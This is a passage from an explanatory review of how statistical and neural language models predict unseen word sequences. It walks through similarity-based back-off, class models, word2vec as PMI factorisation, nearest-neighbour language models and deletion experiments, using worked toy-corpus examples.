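Here n_r is the number of different bigrams that occur exactly r times. In the corpus of Brown and colleagues, 8,045,024 bigrams occurred once and 2,065,469 occurred twice, so a bigram that occurred once counts as only 0.51 occurrences. The probability of a word w after a word c is then

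P̂(w | c) = r*/count(c) if "c w" occurs in the corpus, and α(c) P_r(w | c) if it does not

where α(c) makes the probabilities add up to one. Ordinary back-off uses the overall frequency of w for P_r, whatever c is. Dagan and colleagues change only this part.

They measure how much the next-word distribution of another word c′ differs from that of c by the KL divergence between the two, D(c ‖ c′), also known as relative entropy. The set S(c) contains the words with the smallest divergences, up to a maximum number and a maximum distance. Their predictions go into a weighted average:

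P_SIM(w | c) = Σ_{c′ in S(c)} W(c, c′) P(w | c′) / Σ_{c′ in S(c)} W(c, c′), with W(c, c′) = 10^(−β D(c ‖ c′))

A larger β gives the closest words more influence. Finally, P_r mixes this average with the overall word frequency:

P_r(w | c) = γ P(w) + (1 − γ) P_SIM(w | c)

In Cho's corpus of "three teams", "four teams" and "four groups", "teams" has a probability of 1 after "three" and 1/2 after "four". The divergence from "three" to "four" is 1 × log(1 / 0.5) = log 2, or about 0.69. Because "four" is the only neighbour, its weight cancels, and P_SIM gives "groups" a probability of 0.5 after "three".

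How much of this survives in the final estimate depends on the reserved probability. Take the six-phrase corpus, which adds "drink water", "sip water" and "sip milk", and let a phrase that occurs once count as 0.51. The estimates after "three", with γ = 0.15, are

| | teams | groups | water | milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary back-off | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Back-off with similar words | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

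Ordinary back-off again prefers the more frequent "water". The similarity-based model prefers "groups" because "four" is the only other word that "teams" follows.

The divergence in the other direction, from "four" to "three", is infinite because "groups" follows "four" but never "three". Dagan and colleagues avoid infinite values by computing divergences from ordinary back-off estimates, which are never zero. They see the asymmetry as an advantage because, in their view, words with sharply concentrated distributions are more informative about other words than words with flat ones. In Cho's corpus, the unsmoothed divergence instead favours the word with the flatter distribution, so "four" can help to predict what follows "three", but not the other way round.

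The inference also has a gap, because an unseen follower such as "groups" has zero probability after "three" and so contributes nothing to D(three ‖ four) before smoothing. The method assumes that words with similar probabilities for the followers that did occur also have similar probabilities for the missing ones. Dagan, Lee and Pereira (1999) acknowledge in their extended account, *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, that the justification is heuristic and empirical.

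### Tests on newspaper text

The first test used 40.5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Dagan and colleagues tuned the settings on separate text and chose up to 60 neighbours, β = 4 and γ = 0.15. With γ this small, similar words contributed far more to the estimate than overall frequency did. On 18,000 words of new text, perplexity for unseen bigrams was 20 percent lower than with ordinary back-off. Because only 10.6 percent of the bigrams were unseen, overall perplexity fell by 2.4 percent, from 237.4 to 231.7.

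They also used the similarity-based model to choose between possible transcriptions of 403 spoken sentences. It disagreed with ordinary back-off on 96 words where one of the two was right, and it was right on 64 of them. For example, it chose "he whispers to an aide" where back-off chose "he whispers to made a". The overall error rate fell only from 21.4 to 20.9 percent, since most errors had other causes.

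The 1999 paper removes word frequency as a clue to isolate the effect of similarity. Dagan and colleagues extracted verbs and their direct objects from 44 million words of Associated Press news. They paired each verb with another of similar frequency, such as "make" with "take", and treated the pair as an ambiguous "pseudo-word". Given a noun such as "plans", a model had to choose which of the two verbs had occurred with it. None of the 17,152 test combinations appeared in the training data.

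Ordinary back-off chose correctly about 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The similarity-based methods did almost 40 percent better. Averaging over other nouns with random weights did much worse than averaging with similarity weights, so the gain did not come from averaging alone.

The most accurate measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

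J(c, c′) = ½ D(c ‖ m) + ½ D(c′ ‖ m), where m is the average distribution

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, never exceeds log 2 and needs no smoothing. It is 0.22 for "three" and "four". By this measure, the nouns closest to "guy" included "kid", "thing" and "man". By the measure Essen and Steinbiss had used, the closest was "role", partly because "play" often takes both "role" and "guy" as its object.

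Removing word pairs that occurred only once made every similarity-based method less accurate but hardly affected ordinary back-off. The *Wall Street Journal* models had left out such pairs to save space, so the 20 percent gain may understate what the method can do.

### Sorting words into classes

Brown and colleagues had taken a different approach two years before the first of these papers. Their model assigns every word to exactly one class and predicts in two stages. For bigrams, with C(w) as the class of w,

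P(w | c) = P(w | C(w)) × P(C(w) | C(c))

A class-based bigram model first predicts the next class from the class of the previous word, then picks a word according to its share of all occurrences of its class. For example, "three" and "four" might form one class, and "teams" and "groups" another that always follows it. If "groups" makes up a third of its class, it gets a probability of 1/3 after both "three" and "four", even though its true share after "four" is 1/2. A neural model that put the two contexts at a single point would have to use this same distribution for both.

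To find the classes, the algorithm starts with a separate class for each word and repeatedly merges two classes. It chooses the merger that loses the least average mutual information between neighbouring classes:

I = Σ P(C₁ C₂) log [P(C₂ | C₁) / P(C₂)]

Brown and colleagues show that, for a long text, the average log-probability under the class bigram model is I minus a quantity that doesn't depend on the classes. Each merger therefore worsens the fit as little as possible. In Cho's corpus, merging "three" with "four" lowers I by 0.17, the same as the rise in average loss from 0.462 to 0.637 calculated earlier. Even this procedure was too slow for vocabularies above 5,000 words, so Brown and colleagues gave the most frequent words their own classes and added the others one at a time.

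The algorithm sorted 260,741 words from the corpus into 1,000 classes. One class contained the days of the week, and another contained "that" with its misspellings "tha" and "theat". Some classes were less convincing, such as one that grouped "Minister" with "mover".

Replacing words with classes reduced the expected share of unseen trigrams in new text from 14.7 to 3.8 percent, but it also made the predictions less precise. On a separate collection of about a million words, the class trigram model had a perplexity of 271, compared with 244 for the word trigram model. Mixing the two models lowered the perplexity to 236.

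Class models lose precision because their formula makes every word in a class generalise in the same way. People say "Thank God it's Friday" but rarely "Thank God it's Thursday", and a model that puts both days in one class can distinguish them only by their overall frequency. If "one" and "four" are in the same class, "teams" is equally likely after either word. Pereira, Tishby and Lee (1993) relaxed this restriction with "soft" clustering, which lets a word belong to several classes with different probabilities.

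### Word vectors as a compressed table of counts

Learned vectors allow degrees of similarity without grouping words into classes. The connection with counting is clearest in word2vec, a program that learns word vectors from text. Its skip-gram method learns which words occur near each other, typically within a few positions on either side, rather than predicting the next word from a whole context. It gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the "word" and one for when it is the "neighbour".

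Training with negative sampling compares each real pair with k pairs whose neighbour comes at random from the corpus. The model has to tell real pairs from random ones, using σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) as the probability that a pair is real, where x is the inner product of its two vectors. Let n(w, c) be the number of times w and c occur as a pair, n(w) and n(c) their separate totals, and N the total number of pairs. The part of the training objective that involves x is

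n(w, c) log σ(x) + k [n(w) n(c) / N] log σ(−x)

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, find the best value of x by setting the slope to zero:

n(w, c) σ(−x) = k [n(w) n(c) / N] σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, the solution is

x = log [n(w, c) N / (n(w) n(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair, the logarithm of how often the two words occur together divided by how often they would by chance. The method thus factorises a matrix by fitting word and neighbour vectors so that their inner products reproduce the table of PMI values, shifted by log k.

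A softmax language model has a similar target. Its logits are the log-probabilities plus log Z(c), so Yang and colleagues describe language modelling as factorising the matrix of log-probabilities, up to one arbitrary constant per context. Since log P(w | c) equals PMI(w, c) + log P(w), the inner product is PMI(w, c) + log Z(c) if each word has a bias equal to log P(w). However, c is a single nearby word in skip-gram and everything before the next word in a language model.

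Both results assume that the vectors have enough components. Levy and Goldberg let every inner product vary independently. Yang and colleagues require enough components to avoid the rank limit described earlier, and an encoder that can produce any context vector. They also assume that every word has a positive probability after every context. That may be true of language, but in a corpus many pairs of word and context have a count of zero.

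For Cho's three phrases, treating the first word as c and the second as w, the PMI values are

| | three | four |
|---|---|---|
| teams | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| groups | −∞ | 0.41 |

"Three groups" never occurs, so its PMI is log 0. When n(w, c) is zero, the first term of the skip-gram objective disappears and the second keeps improving as x falls, so no finite value of x is optimal. The same problem arises with log P(w | c) in the softmax. Zhao and colleagues therefore find the direction that the logits approach as they grow, instead of setting the gradient to zero as Levy and Goldberg do. Zhao and colleagues say the finite part of their solution resembles PMI.

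One common remedy replaces the infinite entries with 0, but Levy and Goldberg point out that this is inconsistent. In the table above, the unseen pair "three groups" would then score higher than "four teams", which does occur. Positive PMI avoids the problem by also replacing all negative values with 0.

### Why an imperfect copy generalises

Vectors that reproduced the table exactly would rule out "three groups" just as the counts do, so here too generalisation depends on the vectors having too few components to copy the table exactly. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, note that in practice the vectors always have too few, so what matters is which approximation the model learns.

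Levy and Goldberg's experiments on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia show that fitting the training objective more closely doesn't always give better results. A table of shifted positive PMI values came within 0.0001 percent of the objective's best possible value, while skip-gram vectors with 1,000 components missed it by 6 to 7 percent. The table did about as well as the vectors at judging word similarity, and slightly better on a mixed set of analogies. But on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", accuracy reached 63 percent with the vectors and at most 47 percent with the table. Levy and Goldberg suspect that the vectors do better because their training objective gives frequent pairs more weight.

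The usual least-squares approximation handles the PMI matrix badly. Pairs that almost never occur together have huge negative values, and the approximation spends much of its capacity on them. Karkada and colleagues simplify the word2vec loss so that its target stays finite. If ρ is the ratio of a pair's actual frequency to its frequency by chance, the target in the simplest case is

2(ρ − 1) / (ρ + 1)

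This is close to log ρ when ρ is near 1, but falls only to −2 when the pair never occurs. With suitable weights on the word pairs and one vector per word, training from very small initial vectors learns the components of this matrix one after another, largest first. The components grow along the same S-shaped curves as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. On 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model and word2vec learned similar vectors in a similar order.

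In the full matrix for the six-phrase corpus, "groups", "water" and "milk" all score −2 after "three". If we keep only the two largest components, which are nearly equal in size, the scores become −1.2 for "groups", −1.7 for "water" and −2.6 for "milk". The phrases that do occur raise "groups" above the other two, even though "three groups" never occurs in the corpus.

The same effect appears with real words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, and derived from this that the months' vectors should form a circle. Both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a large language model did. When they removed every sentence that mentions two months together, the circle remained in word vectors with a moderate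 number of components. Many other words are tied to the time of year, and their counts are enough to put the months in order.

### What a learned similarity changes

All these methods use shared contexts to fill gaps in the counts, but they differ in what they compare and in how finely they distinguish degrees of similarity:

| Method | What it compares | Source of the similarity | Degrees of similarity |
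|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based model | single words | a formula applied to the counts | graded |
| Class-based model | single words | a search for the best classes | same class or not |
| Skip-gram | single words | training | graded |
| Neural language model | whole contexts | training | graded |

An explicit formula is more stable than learned vectors. If "three teams" occurs ten times instead of once, the similarity-based model reserves less probability for unseen followers of "three", but still assigns most of it to "groups". A neural model trained without limit eventually loses this preference, because the vectors that store the similarity also have to fit the counts. However, a neural model can learn which differences matter for prediction, without anyone having to choose a divergence or a number of neighbours.

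Dagan and colleagues thought their method could in principle compare two-word contexts as well as single words, and expected it to help more there because more of the n-grams would be unseen. But a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million two-word contexts, and a table of their similarities would have 1.6 × 10^17 entries. They concluded that longer contexts would need "more compact or approximate representations", a description that fits the context vector of a neural language model.

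Even then, a context that never occurred would have no following words to compare, so a neural model needs its encoder to place it among the other contexts. Training affects how regular the model's predictions are. Golowich and colleagues found that their tables of logits for whole contexts and continuations were not close to low rank at the start of training but became so early on.

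## Evidence from trained language models

Cho makes three claims that experiments can test separately: that neural language models predict unseen n-grams well, that contexts with the same followers have nearby context vectors, and that this closeness causes the good predictions. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim, and some supports the second. None of the experiments below tests the third directly, by changing which context vectors lie close together and measuring the effect on predictions for unseen n-grams.

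### Neural models against counts

Bengio and colleagues compared their 2003 model with the best counting methods of the time on the Brown corpus, Brown University's collection of varied English texts. They trained on 800,000 words, chose settings on another 200,000 and tested on the remaining 181,000.

| Model | Perplexity on the test text |
|---|---|
| Interpolated trigram model | 336 |
| Best Kneser–Ney back-off model | 321 |
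| Best class-based model (500 classes) | 312 |
| Neural model without a hidden layer | 310 |
| Neural model with a hidden layer | 268 |
| Neural model averaged with the trigram model | 252 |

The best counting model had a perplexity 24 percent higher than that of the best neural model, which scored 252. But the 252 depends partly on counting, because Bengio and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities with those of the trigram model. That network scored 276 by itself, and the best network without averaging scored 268. Averaging helped every network they tried, which suggests that the two kinds of model make errors on different words.

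The neural model also made better use of longer contexts. Going from two to four words of context lowered the perplexity of an otherwise identical network from 293 to 279, while the Kneser–Ney models improved only from 323 to 321. Learning the input embeddings together with the rest of the network also seems to have mattered, since Bengio and colleagues tried fixed word vectors computed from co-occurrence counts without success.

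The gap was smaller on 14 million words of Associated Press news. The neural model, again averaged with a trigram model, reached 109, and the best back-off model reached 117. We would expect a smaller gap if similarity between words matters most when counts are sparse. However, the network made only five passes through this text, which took about three weeks on 40 processors, and more training might have improved it.

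These experiments test generalisation to new text but not the geometry of the vectors. They also don't isolate unseen n-grams, because perplexity averages over every word in the test text, including those that complete n-grams seen in training.

Neural models' advantage over count-based models has since grown much larger. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reports the effect of combining n-gram models with a transformer trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. The transformer had a perplexity of about 18, and adding the n-gram models lowered it by only 0.2.

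Neural models also produce n-grams that do not appear in their training text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) examined text generated by several models trained on WikiText-103. Most of the sequences of five or more words in this text were new. Only 2 to 3 percent of its bigrams and 17 to 22 percent of its trigrams were new, compared with 6 and 31 percent in human-written test articles. For sequences longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

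Merrill and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the Pythia models, whose text was more novel than human text for short n-grams and less novel for n above 4. The results may differ because the 2021 study took its human text from held-out articles, which Merrill and colleagues avoided because such articles overlap with the training text. Merrill and colleagues also found that larger models produced less novel text, and that models predicted the ends of n-grams better when those n-grams were frequent in training.

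Novelty is weak evidence of generalisation, since a program that picked words at random would produce even more new n-grams.

### Predicting from the nearest stored contexts

If contexts followed by the same words have nearby vectors, a model should be able to predict the word after a new context by looking up which words followed the contexts nearest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues built this lookup into a nearest-neighbour language model.

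They began with a trained transformer and ran it over its training text once more. At each position they stored a pair: a vector f(c) of 1,024 numbers, which the transformer computes from the context, and the word that came next. For WikiText-103 this gave 103 million pairs. To predict the word after a new context c, the system finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to f(c) and weights each one by its distance:

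P_kNN(w | c) ∝ Σ exp(−‖f(c_i) − f(c)‖²)

The sum runs over the neighbours c_i that came before w in the training text. The system then mixes these probabilities with those of the transformer:

P(w | c) = λ P_kNN(w | c) + (1 − λ) P_LM(w | c)

On WikiText-103 the best value of λ was 0.25.

Suppose there are only three neighbours, at squared distances of 1, 2 and 2. The closest was followed by "groups" and the other two by "teams". Their weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14, so the lookup gives "groups" a probability of 0.58. If the transformer gives "groups" a probability of 0.10, the mixture gives it 0.22.

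The lookup lowered perplexity on new articles from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. Adding a cache of recent words from the same article lowered it to 15.79, the best result on this test at the time.

The vectors capture more than the last few words. One test passage, about an early New Zealand rugby team, ended with "impact on the", and the next word was "development". Several of the retrieved contexts also ended with "impact on the", but some were followed by other words, such as "district" and "game". The closest context was about the same team and was followed by "development". The lookup gave "development" a probability of 0.998, compared with 0.124 from the transformer alone.

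Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether a network that had memorised its training text could replace the stored pairs. They trained a transformer without dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network. The transformer reached zero loss on the training text, but its perplexity on new text was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the original model. Mixing its predictions with the original model's lowered perplexity by only 0.1, while the stored pairs lowered it by 1.9. Memorised text therefore helped much only when it was combined with vectors from a network that had not memorised everything.

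The lookup also works for stored contexts that were not in the training text. A transformer trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59. When it could look up contexts from 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, its perplexity fell to 13.73, lower than the 15.17 of a transformer trained on all 3 billion. The test contexts and nearly all the stored contexts were new to the first transformer, but it still placed many of them near others with the same next word.

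### Where the gain comes from

These results support Cho's claim about closeness, but Khandelwal and colleagues got their best results with a vector computed just before the context vector h(c) in Cho's argument. The last layer of a transformer consists of an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which outputs h(c). The best results came from using the input to that network.

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found the same difference with a transformer of their own. The table gives the perplexities on WikiText-103 using Euclidean distance:

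| Stored vector | Khandelwal and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | 17.96 | 21.75 |
| Context vector h(c) | 17.07 | 20.73 |
| Input to the last feed-forward network | 16.06 | 19.17 |

The context vector gave less than half of the gain in both studies. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward network mainly serves prediction, while its input vector better represents the context.

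Xu and colleagues then tried to get the same gain without looking up neighbours. They trained a second output layer that used the input to the last feed-forward network, and mixed its predictions with the original ones. Perplexity fell to 20.35, a drop about 55 percent as large as the one from the lookup. More than half of the improvement can therefore come from predicting with a second vector, whether or not similar contexts are close together.

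For the context vector itself, a retrained output layer did slightly better than the lookup, with a perplexity of 20.69. Neighbouring context vectors could still share a next word, because searching for neighbours adds little if the original output layer already makes good use of the closeness between contexts. The size of the lookup's gain is therefore a poor measure of how often they do.

A faster search that misses some of the nearest neighbours predicted the text better than an exact search, with a perplexity of 19.17 compared with 19.74. Xu and colleagues suspect that the inexact search reduces overfitting to the stored text. In some cases, none of the 1,024 neighbours had the correct next word, so the lookup alone would have given that word a probability of zero.

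The rest of the gain seems to depend on the stored contexts. Perplexity kept falling as Xu and colleagues added more of them, up to the full 150 million. Giving each word several output vectors reduced perplexity only about half as much as the lookup did.

A later paper, *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022), proposed giving the lookup more weight when the retrieved contexts are similar in meaning to the new one. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) found that the lookup helps with tasks that depend on memory but not with those that require combining several pieces of information. Even when the lookup retrieved the right information, the models often failed to reach the correct answer. Khandelwal and colleagues had already observed that the largest gains came from names, facts and near-duplicate sentences, so part of the drop in perplexity reflects better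 recall rather than better handling of new combinations.

Experiments with nearest-neighbour models show that using the closeness between context vectors can improve predictions, but they don't show how much an ordinary transformer relies on that closeness when it predicts an unseen n-gram.

### Do tighter clusters go with better predictions?

Another approach is to measure the geometry of many models and check whether those with tighter clusters predict new text better. Wu and Papyan (2024) did this in *Linguistic Collapse* with 230 transformers trained on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories. The models had 3.4 million to 205 million parameters and trained for one, three or ten passes through the data.

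They looked for neural collapse, the pattern in which all contexts with the same next word converge to one point. For each of the 29,233 tokens w, they computed the average μ_w of the context vectors that came before it, and the average squared distance σ_w² of those vectors from μ_w. Their measure of overlap between the clusters of two tokens w and v is

(σ_w² + σ_v²) / (2 ‖μ_w − μ_v‖⁴)

This ratio is small when two clusters are compact and far apart. The usual version divides by the square of the distance between them. Wu and Papyan used the fourth power to give more weight to pairs of clusters that are hard to tell apart.

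The overlap shrank as models became larger and trained for longer, and models with less overlap had a lower loss on new stories. Some of this trend may come from the measure itself. Doubling the length of every vector multiplies the numerator by 4 and the denominator by 16, so the overlap falls even though the arrangement is the same. The cluster averages did move further from their common centre in wider and longer-trained models.

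A larger model may also have tighter clusters and better predictions without one causing the other. Wu and Papyan therefore trained 21 copies of a single two-layer model, changing only the order of the training data. The table shows how much of the variation in the copies' loss on new text each measure accounts for (R²), and how often chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong (p):

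| Measure | R² | p |
|---|---|---|
| Low overlap between clusters | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Cluster averages equally long | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Cluster averages at equal angles | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Cluster averages evenly spread over a sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Output vectors aligned with cluster averages | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Alignment equally strong for all tokens | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Softmax and nearest cluster average choose the same token | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

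The overlap measure is closest to Cho's claim, but with model size fixed it explains only 19 percent of the variation and is barely significant. Seven independent measures with no relation to the loss would still have a 30 percent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The evidence is stronger for the even spread and for the agreement between the two ways of choosing a token. All 21 copies were small and trained for only one pass, so the results may not hold for larger models.

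Grouping contexts by a single next token also fits language poorly, because the same context can be followed by different tokens. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. Such a context belongs to several clusters at once, which prevents full collapse. In the theory of the end of training, contexts converge when they share the same set of next tokens.

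The models' clusters were far from perfectly evenly spaced. Perfectly even spacing would make all pairs of clusters equally similar, which might seem to conflict with the idea that generalisation depends on similar words. As the models grew, the average cosine between clusters fell while the variation between pairs rose, which Wu and Papyan interpret as similarity becoming concentrated in certain pairs.

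Wu and Papyan found only a correlation between geometry and generalisation. They did not change the geometry directly, so something else that varies with the order of the data could have affected both.

### After a word that does not fit

In *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, Bau and Andreas (2021) studied what models predict after contexts that are very unlikely to have occurred in training, which perplexity and clustering do not show. The last word of these contexts does not fit, as in "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". A back-off model would drop the earlier words and predict from "ate" alone.

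They compared each neural model's predictions with two simple alternatives. The local prediction P_L uses only the last word, as a bigram model does. The global prediction P_G ignores the last word and averages over the words that would have been likely in its place. They also tried two ways of combining the predictions. A linear mixture averages the probabilities, while a log-linear mixture multiplies powers of them:

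P(w) ∝ P_G(w)^a × P_L(w)^b

Suppose the global prediction gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the local prediction gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. An equal linear mixture gives 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. A log-linear mixture with a = b = 1/2 gives 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, favouring the second word, which is reasonably likely in both predictions.

Bau and Andreas trained transformers and recurrent networks on English, Finnish and Mandarin, and on artificial languages where they could guarantee that the test contexts were impossible. The local prediction was closer to the models' behaviour in English and the artificial languages, while the global prediction was closer in Finnish and Mandarin. A mixture of the two often did much better than either, and the log-linear mixture did slightly better than the linear one. In some cases it predicted a model's behaviour almost as well as a second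 model trained on the same data from a different random initialisation.

The softmax might explain why a log-linear mixture fits. If the context vector is the sum of one part that depends on the earlier words and another that depends on the last word, each logit is also a sum of two parts. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so the model multiplies the two sets of predictions. Bau and Andreas proved a related result for a simpler model with separate features for the last word and the earlier words, but noted that deep networks may not represent contexts this way.

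Bau and Andreas didn't examine the context vectors, so their experiment tests generalisation but not geometry. The models were small by today's standards, and the English ones trained on only 20,000 sentences. The tests used 200 contexts for natural languages and 100 for the artificial ones. Bau and Andreas fitted the mixture weights to the same contexts they tested the mixtures on, which favours the mixtures somewhat.

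### Removing a construction from the training text

Large models train on so much text that it is hard to know whether it included a given phrase. One solution is to delete every example of a construction from a corpus, train a new model on the rest and test whether it still accepts the construction.

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studies phrases such as "a beautiful five days". English normally doesn't allow "a" before a plural noun, but it does in this construction. The paper's corpus of 100 million words contained 2,448 examples, in about 0.02 percent of its utterances.

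A model passed a test item if it preferred the correct phrase to all four altered versions, which changed the word order or left out the article, adjective or number. Random choices would pass 6.25 percent of the time. The scores were adjusted for the frequency of the individual words.

Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70 percent of the items. After Misra and Mahowald removed all the examples they could find, newly trained models still passed 47 percent. Bigram and 4-gram models trained on the full corpus passed none. The search may have missed a few examples, but a further experiment suggested that these could not explain the result. When 300 examples of an incorrect word order remained in the corpus, the models learned almost nothing from them.

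The models also remained sensitive to meaning after the deletion. Like people, they gave low scores to phrases such as "a blue five pencils", where the adjective describes each pencil rather than the group.

Misra and Mahowald then removed other constructions from the training text to find out what the models had generalised from. Removing two kinds of phrase that treat a plural as a single unit, as in "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", made the unseen construction 36.5 percent less likely on average. Removing a larger amount of unrelated text had less effect.

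Another important but much simpler cue was that adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do in the corpus, which favours the correct "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". Removing sentences until adjectives and numbers followed the article equally often made the correct phrase considerably less likely in both the 4-gram and neural models.

Phrases such as "the beautiful five days" contributed almost nothing, although they differ from the target construction only in the article. By the substitution test, they should be among the best evidence, because "the" and "a" share so many environments. The models may have had enough other evidence without them, but the result shows that the most obvious substitution isn't always the most useful evidence.

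Among the models trained on examples, those whose examples contained many different adjectives or nouns gave higher scores to new examples than those whose examples repeated the same few. Similarly, Reeder and colleagues found that people generalise less when the same incomplete set of combinations keeps recurring.

### Tracing the indirect evidence

Patil and colleagues (2024) applied the deletion method to 15 grammatical phenomena and found that models could still learn them, usually with a modest loss of accuracy. The models must therefore have learned them from other sentences, but the deletions did not show which ones. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for those sentences without guessing in advance what they would be.

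They tested models on pairs of sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". For every training sentence, they then estimated how much it contributed to the model's preference for the correct versions. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a training sentence, and q the gradient of a loss that falls as the preference for the correct versions grows. The score is

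qᵀ B g / √(gᵀ B g)

where B is an approximate inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Apart from a constant, this is a cosine between the two gradients, measured with B. A sentence scores high if learning to predict it changes the model's parameters in much the same direction as learning the grammatical preference does.

For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring of the others (about 2.5 percent of the corpus), and retrained the model from the same starting weights. Accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This was true for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The difference ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The largest drops were mostly for phenomena that the original models had learned poorly.

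Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by only 0.3, so the removed sentences were not simply useful for everything. They had only slightly more words in common with the test pairs than random sentences did, so shared vocabulary did not explain the effect. However, they met the structural conditions for the phenomenon, at least in part, 4.7 times as often as random sentences did.

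This is causal evidence that certain sentences in the training text help the model to judge others of a kind it may never have seen. It doesn't show whether the contexts in those sentences have nearby vectors, because two sentences can change a model's parameters in similar ways without having similar context vectors. Dai and colleagues also cite studies in which generalisation from indirect evidence was weak or failed for some constructions.

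### Generalising first, memorising later

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) measured vectors and predictions while small transformers learned artificial languages. They were testing Morris and colleagues' proposal that models memorise first and generalise later.

The first language has 250 words in five categories of 50. A word from category M always comes before one from N, and a word from P before one from Q. The fifth category supplies filler words. Each of the 5,000 possible pairs occurs once in the full dataset, and about a tenth of them appear only in the test set.

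Wang and colleagues averaged the input embeddings of all the M words and of all the P words, then drew a straight line between the two averages. They fed points on this line to the model as if they were the embeddings of new words. After 300 training steps, the largest model predicted N words from points near the M average and Q words from points near the P average, with a smooth transition in between. It had learned to make sensible predictions even from points that were not the embedding of any word.

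With much more training, this pattern no longer held in the largest model, which had 128-component embeddings. That model eventually gave N words a very low probability at the M average, but still gave them a fairly high probability after actual M words. The pattern weakened less in a model with 32 components and remained stable in one with 8 components that trained for a much shorter time.

These results concern input embeddings, not context vectors. The test of real words is also weaker than it looks, because it doesn't show how much probability the unseen pairs received. Wang and colleagues added up the probabilities of all 50 N words after each M word. About 40 of those N words had followed that M word in training, so a table of counts would also give the N words a total probability of 1.

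The second experiment measures the probability of unseen sequences directly. Its language has six categories of ten words. Every sentence contains one word from each of five categories, in a fixed order, and a filler word from the sixth at the beginning or end. The models trained on half of the 100,000 possible five-word sequences. A model that had learned the rules but memorised no particular sentences would give every correct sentence a probability of one in two million.

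At first, the probabilities of seen and unseen sentences rose together in all three models towards the value the rules justify. The smallest model stayed close to that value. In the largest, seen sentences became more probable than the rules justify, while unseen ones became much less probable. Late in training, after 128 passes through the data without weight decay or dropout, the largest model assigned almost every seen sentence in a sample a higher probability than almost every unseen one.

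A bigram model would also do very well on this test, because every pair of neighbouring words in the unseen sentences occurs many times in training. The experiment therefore shows when a neural model generalises and when it stops, but not that it generalises better than a count-based model.

The timing matches the three-phrase example, where "groups" gains an advantage after "three" early in training and loses it later. It also matches the artificial languages of Zhao and colleagues, where similarities between contexts appear and then fade. Wang and colleagues think training first shapes the whole space of embeddings and later changes only the neighbourhoods of individual words. That would explain both experiments, but they did not measure the vectors in the second or alter them in either, so the loss of structure may accompany the loss of generalisation without causing it.
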